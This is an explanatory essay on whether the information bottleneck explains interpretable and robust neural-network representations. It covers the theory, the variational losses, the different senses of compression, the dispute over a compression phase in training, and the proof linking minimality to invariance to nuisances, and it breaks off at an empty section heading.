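# Does the information bottleneck explain interpretable and robust representations?

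## What the information bottleneck is and what is claimed for it

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing one variable while keeping the information that helps predict another. In machine learning, the first variable is usually an input X, such as a photograph, and the second is a label Y, such as the name of the animal in the photograph. A model computes a representation Z from X and then uses Z to predict Y. The method favors representations that hold a lot of information about Y and little about X.

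Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed the information bottleneck in *The information bottleneck method* as a way to define the relevant part of a signal. Their main example was speech. A transcript needs orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it drops the speaker's voice, so whether it is a good summary depends on what the listener wants. Rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, requires a distortion function that specifies how much each difference between original and copy matters, and nobody knows the right function for speech. Tishby and colleagues instead defined relevance as information about a second variable, Y. The words are relevant if Y is the transcript, and the voice is relevant if Y is the speaker's identity. Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied nearly the same mathematical problem in 1975 for another purpose,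 as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note in their tutorial *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020).

Deep-learning researchers began using the method in 2015, first as a theory of why neural networks generalise and soon afterwards as a training loss. Some also argue that a representation that keeps only what predicts the label should ignore irrelevant variation in the input, keep working when the data change, withstand deliberate attacks, and be easier for people to interpret. Each of these claims needs its own argument, because none of them is part of the method's definition.

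### Entropy, mutual information and a three-bit example

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has about half a bit, since an observer who always guesses heads is seldom wrong. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

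I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables and is zero exactly when they are independent. It depends on the probability distribution, so the same code can hold 1 bit about the label in one collection of photographs and none in another.

In a simple example, the input X consists of three independent fair coin flips. The first is the label Y. The other two, B₁ and B₂, describe the background, where B₁ might be day or night and B₂ grass or sand. The input has 3 bits of entropy and contains 1 bit of information about the label. The table lists some representations Z of the input and their values on the bottleneck objective H(Y|Z) + βI(X;Z), where β ≥ 0 is the penalty for each bit of information Z keeps about the input.

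| Representation Z | I(X;Z), bits about the input | I(Z;Y), bits about the label | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 + β |
| Y alone | 1 | 1 | β |
| Y and B₁ | 2 | 1 | 2β |
| A full copy of X | 3 | 1 | 3β |

Processing an input cannot create information about the label, so I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Y), which is 1 bit here. A representation is sufficient if its I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y). The last three rows are all sufficient, and the label alone is the minimal one because it has the smallest I(X;Z) of any sufficient representation. A low I(X;Z) does not by itself make a representation useful. In the second row, B₁ has the same I(X;Z) as the label but is useless for predicting it.

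A minimal sufficient representation can hold more information about the input than it provides about the label. Suppose that annotators record the first coin wrongly 11% of the time, so the label Y is noisy. The input then holds only half a bit about Y, but a sufficient representation still has to keep the whole first coin, which is 1 bit. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, calls the ideal case I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) the Minimum Necessary Information. The coin example can reach this ideal only without the annotation errors. Fischer expects representations to come close to it in practice, because common image datasets give each distinct image a single label.

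### The objective and the curve of trade-offs

The problem can be stated as finding the map from X to Z, possibly a random one, that has the smallest I(X;Z) while keeping at least a given number of bits about Y. Solving this for every possible minimum traces a curve, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. No encoder can reach a point above the curve, and an encoder below it keeps more bits about the input than it needs to keep that many about Y.

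With the clean label, the curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is flat after that. A copy of the label that is wrong 11% of the time is halfway up the line, at half a bit on each axis. The full copy of the input is on the flat part, two bits to the right of the corner. With noisy annotation, the curve bends because the first fractions of a bit about the coin provide more information about the label than the last ones do.

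Minimizing the objective H(Y|Z) + βI(X;Z) picks a point on this curve. Another bit about the input is worth keeping only if it removes at least β bits of uncertainty about the label. In the clean example, the label-only code scores β and the constant scores 1, so the label-only code is best for any β below 1, and keeping nothing is best above 1. In the noisy example, the curve starts with a slope of about 0.61, so keeping nothing is best for any β above that, and the full coin is optimal only in the limit as β goes to zero.

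Tishby and colleagues also derived what an optimal encoder looks like. In the notation above it satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(1/β) · KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. An input x therefore tends to get the code z whose label probabilities resemble its own. Two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same treatment, however different they look. The eight possible inputs of the clean example fall into two groups of four, one for each label. This is the germ of the later claims about invariance.

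Papers use two opposite conventions for β. The original paper minimises I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so β = 0 sends every input to a single point and a large β gives arbitrarily detailed codes. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use H(Y|Z) + βI(X;Z), where a large β means strong compression. Since H(Y|Z) equals a constant minus I(Z;Y), the two forms have the same solutions when one β is the reciprocal of the other. From here on, a larger β means stronger compression.

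### A loss that a neural network can minimise

The 1999 algorithm finds good codes by cycling through three update equations, but it needs a complete table of the joint distribution of X and Y, and no such table exists for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a loss, usually called VIB, that doesn't require the table. It can be minimised by gradient descent and is never lower than the true objective.

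Their encoder is a network that outputs, for each input x, the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of a Gaussian distribution p(z|x), from which the model draws Z at random. This randomness limits how finely inputs can be distinguished from Z. A second network, the decoder q(y|z), predicts the label from Z. The method also uses a fixed reference distribution r(z), which is a standard Gaussian in their experiments.

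The bound on the label term comes first. H(Y|Z) is the average of −log p(y|z), where p(y|z) is the true probability of the label given the code. Nobody knows that probability, so the loss uses the decoder's estimate, and an average taken with the wrong distribution can only come out higher:

H(Y|Z) ≤ E[−log q(y|z)].

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy that classifiers minimise anyway. The input term works in a similar way. I(X;Z) is the average divergence between the codes of one input, p(z|x), and the codes of all inputs together, p(z). Computing p(z) would mean summing over every possible input, so Alemi and colleagues put r(z) in its place, which again can only raise the value:

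I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

Adding the first bound to β times the second gives the VIB loss:

H(Y|Z) + βI(X;Z) ≤ E[−log q(y|z)] + β · E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

To train with it, the program draws standard Gaussian noise ε and sets z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε. Gradients can then pass through μ and σ because ε does not depend on the network's parameters.

The second inequality can be loose. For example, if the codes average zero, shifting them all by two units along one axis raises the penalty by 2 nats (natural-log units), or about 2.9 bits, without changing the mutual information. A low penalty guarantees that the codes carry few bits about the input, but a high one may only mean that they lie far from the reference.

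On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues measured a test error of 1.38% for a plain network and 1.13% for VIB at β = 10⁻³. Identifying a digit takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and errors rose sharply once β passed roughly 10⁻², where Z held less than that. The best results came when the penalty was between about 10 and 100 bits, well above what a minimal representation of ten classes needs. The penalty is an upper bound on the information in Z, so the true amount may be lower, but these results don't establish that the best-performing networks were minimal.

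Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) replaces the single reference r(z) with a learned reference q(z|y) for each label. The penalty then bounds I(X;Z|Y), the bits about the input beyond those the label accounts for. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, explain that this makes CEB a tighter bound than VIB on the same underlying objective. Their papers set the penalty's strength with a parameter ρ, where β = 1/(1 + e^ρ), so ρ = 0 gives β = ½ and a large ρ switches the bottleneck off.

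### What "compression" refers to

Researchers in this field use "compression" to mean at least four things. In the information bottleneck, it means a lower I(X;Z). This quantity depends only on which inputs Z distinguishes and with what probability, so any reversible change to the codes, such as stretching, rotating or scrambling them, leaves it unchanged.

A second sense of compression is a fall in the number of dimensions. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's total compression as the logarithm of the ratio between the effective dimension of its last layer and that of its first, where effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. A fall from 100 to 10 scores −2.3, and so does one from 1,000 to 100. The number of dimensions does not determine the number of bits.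 The single number 4Y + 2B₁ + B₂ is one-dimensional and holds all three bits of the toy input, while a vector with the label in one coordinate and noise in 255 others fills 256 dimensions and holds only one of those bits. Achille and Soatto also note that a representation with minimal information need not have a small dimension. For language models, *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) treats the coding length of a text and the intrinsic dimension of its representations as separate quantities whose relation has to be measured.

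The same paper distinguishes both from compression of the network's parameters, which engineers achieve by pruning weights or replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank. Compressing the weights need not discard any of the input. The 3×3 identity matrix has six zeros among its nine weights and copies the whole toy input. The row of weights (4, 2, 1), which computes the single number above, has rank 1 and also keeps all three bits. Achille and Soatto introduce another quantity, the information that the trained weights hold about the training set, and prove bounds that connect it to the information in the activations. Counting non-zero weights does not measure this quantity.

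In the remaining, geometric sense, a network compresses when inputs of one class land close together and far from other classes. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested how closely this spread tracks mutual information with the input. They measured spread as the variance within classes divided by the squared distance between class centres, so a small value means tight clusters. In a toy model, either tight clusters or strong noise could produce low mutual information, but only tight clusters gave a small spread. They then trained around 500 networks of eight architectures on five datasets of images and text. If the two kinds of compression went together, mutual information and spread would be positively correlated. In the CEB networks the rank correlation was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data,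 so networks with more information about the input tended to have tighter clusters. In networks with Gaussian dropout, a form of multiplicative noise, the correlation was −0.46 on training data, and across three of those set-ups it ranged from −0.54 to 0.37.

Part of the CEB result arises because the strength setting changes both quantities at once. A weaker bottleneck admits more bits and also lets the classifier fit better, which separates the classes. Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation is a common cause, and they warn that estimates of mutual information in high dimensions depend on the estimator. Even so, spread cannot stand in for I(X;Z), because the sign of the relationship between them changes with the training set-up. The distinction matters for the older dispute over whether ordinary networks compress as they train, because according to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, some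 of the mutual information reported there actually measured clustering.

### The claims, and what would count for or against them

A benefit from training with a bottleneck loss may not come from limiting I(X;Z). VIB also injects noise and pulls the codes towards the origin, and either effect could produce the benefit. In *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) obtained bottleneck-like behaviour on image data with dropout, added noise and a penalty on the squared length of the feature vector. They consider it unclear whether the gains reported for bottleneck losses come from the bottleneck principle or from some unrelated mechanism. A good test of any of the claims therefore compares networks of about equal accuracy, checks that I(X;Z) differs between them, and includes a control with similar noise or regularisation.

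The claim with the strongest theoretical support concerns nuisances, which are variables that affect the input but are statistically independent of the label, like the two background coins. Achille and Soatto prove, under stated conditions, that a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal. To test whether this holds for trained networks, an experimenter can strengthen the compression without reducing accuracy on the label, then train a separate classifier to recover a known nuisance, such as lighting, from Z. The classifier's accuracy should drop towards chance. If it recovers lighting just as well even though I(X;Z) has fallen, the claim fails for that nuisance. This can happen when compression is partial. In the toy example, going from 3 bits to 2 can remove B₂ entirely and leave B₁ intact.

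Distribution shift is a harder case, because the objective refers only to the training distribution. Fischer hypothesizes that models fail on unfamiliar data because they retain too much information about their training data. Fischer and Alemi define robustness broadly, as the ability to keep making valid predictions as the test distribution moves away from the training set. Results would support the hypothesis if a compressed network lost less accuracy under several kinds of shift than the same architecture after ordinary training, given equal accuracy on unshifted data. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if the compressed network relied more on a spurious feature, such as grass behind cows, which predicts the label in the training photographs but not in photographs taken on a beach.

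Alemi and colleagues offer an intuition for why the bottleneck might resist adversarial changes, which are small edits to an input chosen to cause an error. Each input maps to a cloud of codes instead of a point, so a tiny perturbation is less likely to affect the output. Fischer calls the link to adversarial robustness a hypothesis and tests it by experiment. The reasoning has an obvious gap, because mutual information is an average over inputs and an attacker looks for the worst one. Higher accuracy under the strongest attacks available, at a fixed edit size, would support the claim. An advantage that shrinks as the attack improves would count against it, because a network can defeat a weak attack by giving it uninformative gradients while the damaging edits still exist. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*,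 report an observation of this kind and conclude that earlier work had overestimated the robustness.

The argument that the bottleneck makes representations interpretable usually relies on disentanglement, the hope that each component of Z follows one factor of the input, such as shape or colour. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proves that if a component is a minimal representation of one factor, then once that factor is known, the other factors and nuisances do not affect the component. Someone inspecting the component could then label it "shape". But the proof assumes minimality with respect to a single factor, whereas the bottleneck compresses with respect to the label as a whole. Achille and Soatto also point out that any reversible recoding preserves sufficiency, minimality and invariance, so a scrambled code scores as well on the objective as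 a legible one. The interpretability claim would be supported if people given the compressed features named them more consistently, or predicted the model's outputs more accurately, than people given the same number of features from an equally accurate uncompressed model. If they do no better although I(X;Z) is lower, or if the gain disappears once both groups see the same number of features, compression in the bottleneck's sense has not made the model easier to interpret.

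## Whether the trade-off exists and whether trained networks make it

In the clean three-coin example, the best code under the bottleneck objective jumped from the label alone to a constant at β = 1, instead of gradually giving up accuracy to hold fewer bits about the input as β rose. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) prove in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that this happens whenever the input determines the label. Most image-classification datasets meet that condition because they give each image a single label, even if annotators would disagree about some of the images.

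### One solution for every β between 0 and 1

A representation cannot hold more bits about the label than it holds about the input, or more than the H(Y) bits that the label contains. When X determines Y, a code can reach these limits by outputting the correct label with probability α and a blank otherwise. This code holds αH(Y) bits about the input and the same number about the label. As α goes from 0 to 1, it therefore moves along a straight line from (0, 0) to (H(Y), H(Y)), after which the information bottleneck curve is flat.

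Since I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;Y), the objective has a floor for any β between 0 and 1:

H(Y|Z) + βI(X;Z) ≥ (1 − β)H(Y|Z) + βH(Y) ≥ βH(Y).

A copy of the label reaches this floor whatever β is. Except at β = 0 and β = 1, any code that loses label information or keeps extra bits about the input scores worse. At β = 1, all points on the slope score equally well. At β = 0, which is ordinary training with no compression penalty, all points on the flat part do. If the labels are slightly noisy, within a small ε of being deterministic, every optimum still lies within a distance of order −ε log ε from the corner.

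When accuracy changes smoothly with β in a VIB experiment on clean labels, the experiment departs from the ideal curve, for example because of loose bounds, a limited encoder or imperfect optimisation. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest penalising the square of I(X;Z) instead, so that the amount of information kept changes gradually with β. With a one-bit label, the best code then holds 1/(2β) bits for any β above ½, which is half a bit at β = 1 and a quarter of a bit at β = 2.

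They tried both penalties on MNIST with a network whose bottleneck was two noisy units. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code that kept about 8 nats of information about the input, ten tight clusters with one digit each, and a single cluster that carried no information about the digit. The single cluster appeared at β ≈ 0.45 instead of 1, probably because of the practical limits just mentioned. With the squared penalty, the number of clusters fell from ten to six, then three, then one as β rose from 0.05 to 2.

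Those clusters are discouraging for anyone who hopes to interpret a compressed code. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had a cluster to themselves and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The objective contains no measure of how similar two classes are. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it would not favor merging border collies with golden retrievers over merging either with teapots. The code that erases the label at random scores as well as the most sensible grouping.

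### Infinite mutual information

Whether ordinary training compresses is a separate question, and compression is hard to measure. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X;Z) is then infinite for a continuous input. A real number has unlimited digits, so even one neuron can hold unlimited detail, and dividing its activation by 1,000 loses none of it.

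Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that when the set of inputs is finite, strictly increasing activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, send different inputs to different activations for practically any setting of the weights. The layer's activations then determine the input exactly, so I(X;Z) equals H(X) before, during and after training.

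Researchers get a finite, changing value for the information by binning the activations or adding random noise to them before the calculation, neither of which is part of the network itself. Binning divides each neuron's range into intervals and records only the interval in which the activation falls, so the result depends on the width of the bins. For a network with 4,096 possible inputs, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the curves flatten at a constant 12 bits as the bins shrink. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also warns that finite values generally require a choice of this kind.

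Goldfeld and colleagues use a single tanh neuron to show that the resulting number depends on how many groups of inputs remain distinguishable at a given noise level. The neuron receives one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and only 3 belongs to the positive class. As the weight grows during training, the outputs for the other three inputs cluster near −1. If the inputs are equally likely, the noiseless neuron's output always carries 2 bits about the input, because the four outputs always differ. With a little noise added to the output, the information falls to 1.5 bits once two of the outputs become indistinguishable, and to about 0.8 bits once the third joins them.

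### The dispute over a compression phase

The claim that networks compress as they train comes from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained a small tanh network to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes, binned its activations, and plotted each layer's I(X;Z) against its I(Z;Y) in a diagram known as the information plane. Both quantities rose at first, in what they called the fitting phase. Then I(X;Z) fell during a longer compression phase. They proposed that this compression explains why deep networks generalise, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data.

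They also suggested that later layers trade some label information for compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that this cannot happen in a network that classifies every training example correctly. Its last hidden layer holds all H(Y) bits about the label, so every earlier layer must hold them too. The layers can differ only in how much other information they keep. The 2017 demonstration used an artificial task with noisy labels.

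Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. On MNIST, with a different estimator, tanh layers compressed again and ReLU layers did not.

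A one-neuron model explains the difference. A tanh neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, so when the weight is large, almost every output lands in one of the two outermost bins and the binned information falls towards 1 bit. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of its inputs and spreads the other half over a range that widens as the weight grows, so its binned information keeps growing. Saxe and colleagues also describe linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different I(X;Z) once noise is added. Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next produces such a pair, because larger activations stand out more from noise of a fixed size. The two networks generalise identically, so the difference in measured compression explains nothing about their accuracy.

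Their other experiments tested the proposed causes and effects of compression. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no batch noise, produced about as much compression as stochastic gradient descent. Some networks generalised without compressing, and some compressed without generalising. In another experiment, only part of the input was relevant to the task. Information about the irrelevant part fell while the network was fitting the labels, with no separate phase afterwards, even though the total I(X;Z) rose. A network can therefore discard irrelevant variation without reducing the total I(X;Z).

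Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, replied that fixed bins work badly for ReLU networks. The largest activations varied by up to a factor of 100 across layers and epochs, so bins that covered the largest often put all of a layer's activations into the lowest bin. Their method chose new bins for each layer and epoch so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. Across 50 random initialisations of a ReLU network, some runs compressed, some only fitted, some did neither, and the average was nearly flat. Networks with certain other unbounded activation functions compressed on average. Adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly.

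This reply refutes the idea that only saturating functions such as tanh can produce compression. Its support for the link between compression and generalisation is weaker. Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers, and the output-layer correlation may simply reflect how decisively the network separates the classes. The adaptive bins are another choice made outside the network, and Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive them rigorously. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) avoids bins by training decoding models on the activations, and argues that modern ReLU networks do compress. However, a decoder's failure to recover some detail does not prove that the detail is gone, because the decoder may be unable to extract it.

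Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise inside the network during both training and measurement, so that I(X;Z) is finite and describes the model actually in use. Small amounts of noise did little harm. On MNIST, their noiseless network and one with noise of standard deviation 0.05 both averaged 50 errors. In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, I(X;Z) rose while the activations spread out, and it fell when activations for inputs of the same class clustered together. The binned entropy changed similarly. They concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had measured clustering, since the true mutual information could not have changed. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), also favours a geometric reading, and Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), credits the noisy-network study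 with clarifying the geometry.

Goldfeld and colleagues also found that mutual information does not track clustering when the noise is large, because the noise blurs the members of a class together before any cluster forms. They followed single networks through training at a fixed noise level, while Adilova and colleagues found negative correlations by comparing many trained networks, so the two findings do not conflict.

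In the noisy networks, a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters from forming, and the compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. In the unpenalised network, the test loss began to rise at around epoch 3,200 and kept rising while two of the layers compressed. One pair of small networks is not conclusive, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that networks generalise because they compress.

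### The Generalized Information Bottleneck

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that I(X;Z) is unusable in deterministic networks and replace it with a term based on synergy, the information that features provide together but not separately. For example, if a label is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function), neither coin alone is any help in predicting it, but the pair determines it. Their complexity term is

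C = (1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ; Q) + I(Xᵢ; Q)].

Here N is the number of input features, Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the labels, with more weight on output-label pairs that occur more often than chance. When every prediction is right, Q is the label. C is low if the features are informative only in combination. It is 0 for the XOR label and ½ for the earlier example, where the label is the first of three coins.

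With binned estimates, C fell during training for all five activation functions tested, while I(X;Z) fell only for tanh. C also fell in ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Two other estimation methods did not reproduce the ResNet result and gave no interpretable pattern for either quantity. The binned result is also doubtful because it used 5,000 images, each reduced to 50 numbers with 30 bins per number. Almost every image was probably alone in its cell, and such a count contains little information about how the features combine.

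A more basic difficulty is that the definition of C does not include the hidden representation. Suppose two networks classify perfectly in the three-coin example, but one's hidden layer copies all three coins while the other's keeps only the label. C is ½ for both, but I(X;Z) is 2 bits higher for the first, and those 2 bits are the background that compression was supposed to remove. A fall in C therefore shows that the network's outputs have changed, but not that any layer has discarded irrelevant detail.

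Westphal and colleagues prove that, at perfect training accuracy, the original objective, written as a quantity to maximise, never exceeds theirs. They take this to mean that the two are compatible. But raising an upper bound on a quantity does not guarantee that the quantity rises. The VIB bound, by contrast, is useful because it lies above a loss that training is meant to reduce.

Their case that synergy causes good generalisation also has problems. Across ResNets of eight depths, they measured how strongly predictions depended on the interaction between an image and the random cropping and flipping used in training. The stronger this dependence, the smaller the gap between training and test performance (r = −0.79). But depth could affect both quantities, and the measure is not C. Their theoretical argument is that an output with little mutual information with the noise must be insensitive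 to it. The XOR of two fair coins is a counterexample. If noise sometimes flips one coin, the output is independent of whether a flip occurred, so the mutual information is zero, yet every flip reverses the output.

They also report that C tracks adversarial vulnerability, because it stayed high in MNIST networks trained against perturbations of size 1.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of that size can turn any pixel fully black or white. Training went badly, and the high C reflects that failure, so the result does not show that C can identify the more robust of two working classifiers. The Generalized Information Bottleneck is better seen as a new theory about how features combine than as a defense of the old one, because the arguments that connect compression with nuisances need I(X;Z), which C does not measure.

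### Networks in which the bits can be counted

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided an infinite I(X;Z) more directly by training networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has at most 1,024 patterns, so I(X;Z) is at most 10 bits without adding bins or noise.

Even then, a reliable estimate needs enough data. An estimate from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, and it reaches that limit when every sample produces a different pattern. By their calculation, the 10,000 test images of MNIST are enough for about ten binary neurons. An earlier study used 60,000 images to analyse layers of 20 such neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. Many older information-plane plots are therefore unreliable even without the infinity problem.

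Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets with various strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a large majority of the experiments, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its maximum. In the examples they plot, the maximum came in the first epoch, whereas in the 2017 account the information rises first and then falls. They also computed rank correlations between the final I(X;Z) and accuracy on held-out data, and the table gives some of these for the last hidden layer. A negative value means that networks with fewer bits about the input tended to be more accurate.

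| Dataset | Network | Correlation of I(X;Z) with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, layers of 1024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | Hourglass, which narrows and widens again | +0.78 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | Fully connected with a narrow layer before the last | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with other layer widths | +0.49 |

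The sign changes between architectures trained on the same data. This is partly because a layer can lose bits by dropping either irrelevant detail or information the task needs, and strong weight decay can cause the latter. Nothnagel and Geiger do not think this fully explains the change, since stronger weight decay increased I(X;Z) in some architectures. They studied small networks and could measure only the narrow layers. Published results for larger networks still disagree. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both fitting and compression in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. It also cites earlier experiments in which ReLU networks showed no compression phase.

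### Using a compression figure as an explanation

Recent work on interpretable models still draws on the 2017 account. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) links minimal representations to generalisation through a memorisation phase followed by a compression phase, and uses its training penalty to encourage that sequence. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), which presents a model for analysing pathology data, plots the model's concept layer on the information plane and treats low information about the input as one sign of a good layer.

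Such a plot can support a claim about the representation if the noise is part of the model or the activations are discrete, if the sample is large enough for the width of the layer, and if the same estimator was used for all the networks being compared. A lower estimate then means that the layer distinguishes fewer kinds of input, on average, under the distribution used for the measurement. The claim is strongest when the estimate is close to the information in the label. One of Nothnagel and Geiger's MNIST networks reached 96.8% accuracy with a last hidden layer that held only slightly more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, so the layer could hold little else about the image.

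Most reported figures are not that close to the minimum, so they don't show which bits were lost. To explain robustness by compression, a researcher would have to show that the lost bits were the ones that caused errors on shifted or attacked inputs. To explain interpretability, a researcher would need evidence about the form of the code, because MNIST networks with nearly the same I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) can group the digits in quite different and equally arbitrary ways.

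## Why compression removes irrelevant variation

Achille and Soatto prove that if a representation Z is sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information the input X has about the label, then reducing I(X;Z) lowers the limit on how much information Z can hold about any nuisance. Any other information Z has about the input could describe the background, the lighting or the pose, and removing it leaves less room for such details. However, a fall in I(X;Z) alone does not show which information Z has lost, and real photographs and trained networks often violate the proof's premises.

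### The bound and its proof

Let n be a nuisance, so that n affects the input and I(Y;n) = 0. Let Z be sufficient, and let it depend on n only through the input. Then

I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, meaning the bits that Z holds about the input beyond the label information available there.

The encoder receives only X, so by the data-processing inequality Z cannot hold more information about the label and the nuisance together than it holds about X:

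I(Z;Y,n) ≤ I(Z;X).

The chain rule splits the left-hand side into the information about the nuisance and the information about the label for someone who already knows the nuisance:

I(Z;n) + I(Z;Y|n) ≤ I(Z;X).

Because n and Y are independent, H(Y|n) = H(Y). Learning n in addition to Z can only reduce the uncertainty about the label, so

I(Z;Y|n) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,n) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).

The inequality still holds if we replace I(Z;Y|n) with the smaller I(Z;Y). Sufficiency means that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and moving this term to the right-hand side gives the bound.

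In the three-coin example, the background coins B₁ and B₂ are nuisances both separately and as a pair.

| Sufficient representation | Surplus | Bits about B₁ | Bits about B₂ | Bits about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y and B₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y and (B₁ XOR B₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surplus equals the information about the pair in every row, as expected from a result by Achille and Soatto. They show that for a discrete label, one can always write the input as a function of the label and a single nuisance that collects everything else. When the input determines the label, the surplus is exactly the information Z holds about that nuisance. A sufficient representation is then independent of every nuisance if and only if it is minimal.

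With noisy labels, even a minimal representation can hold some nuisance information. In the example with 11% annotation errors, the minimal sufficient code is the first coin, and its surplus is half a bit. The coin and label would have the same joint distribution if the coin copied the label 78% of the time, landed heads regardless of the label 11% of the time, and landed tails regardless 11% of the time. Which of these three cases occurs is independent of the label, but the coin carries 0.22 bits of information about it. Every sufficient code must keep the coin, so every sufficient code also keeps this nuisance information.

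Achille and Soatto tested the prediction on MNIST digits with ten small squares placed at random over each image, independently of the digit. They trained classifiers at different compression strengths. To estimate I(Z;n), the information the code keeps about the squares, they trained a second network to judge whether a code belonged to a given pattern of squares or to a random image. The estimate fell as compression increased, while the information about the digit stayed constant. However, they penalized the information in the weights, which their theory connects to I(X;Z) under further assumptions, and they do not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. The result agrees with the direction the bound predicts, but the experiment did not test the bound's numerical value.

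### When compression removes label information

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, state the same bound for "any representation". Without sufficiency it is false. A constant has I(Z;X) = 0, so in the coin example the right-hand side would be −1, and mutual information is never negative. The steps before sufficiency enters do hold for every representation, and they give

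I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y).

In this version, the limit on nuisance information falls only if compression removes something other than label information. For example, changing the code from "Y and B₁" to B₁ alone halves I(Z;X), but the limit stays at 1 bit and the code still contains all of B₁.

Sufficiency also limits how strong the compression can be. Achille and Soatto's corollary for the bottleneck objective applies in the limit β → 0, where the penalty only chooses among sufficient codes. With the noisy coin, for example, any fixed positive β gives up some label information. If a network loses accuracy under a strong penalty, its code is no longer sufficient, so the bound cannot explain any robustness the network gains. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, where I(X;Z) is infinite, the bound holds but rules nothing out.

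In practice, it is hard to tell whether compression has removed only irrelevant information. In another experiment, Achille and Soatto trained a network to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset, then trained a generator to reconstruct each photograph from Z. Under stronger compression, the reconstructions kept hair colour, sex and expression but changed the background and hair style. Achille and Soatto count hair style as a nuisance, although the 40 attributes include bangs and wavy hair.

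### Backgrounds that predict the label

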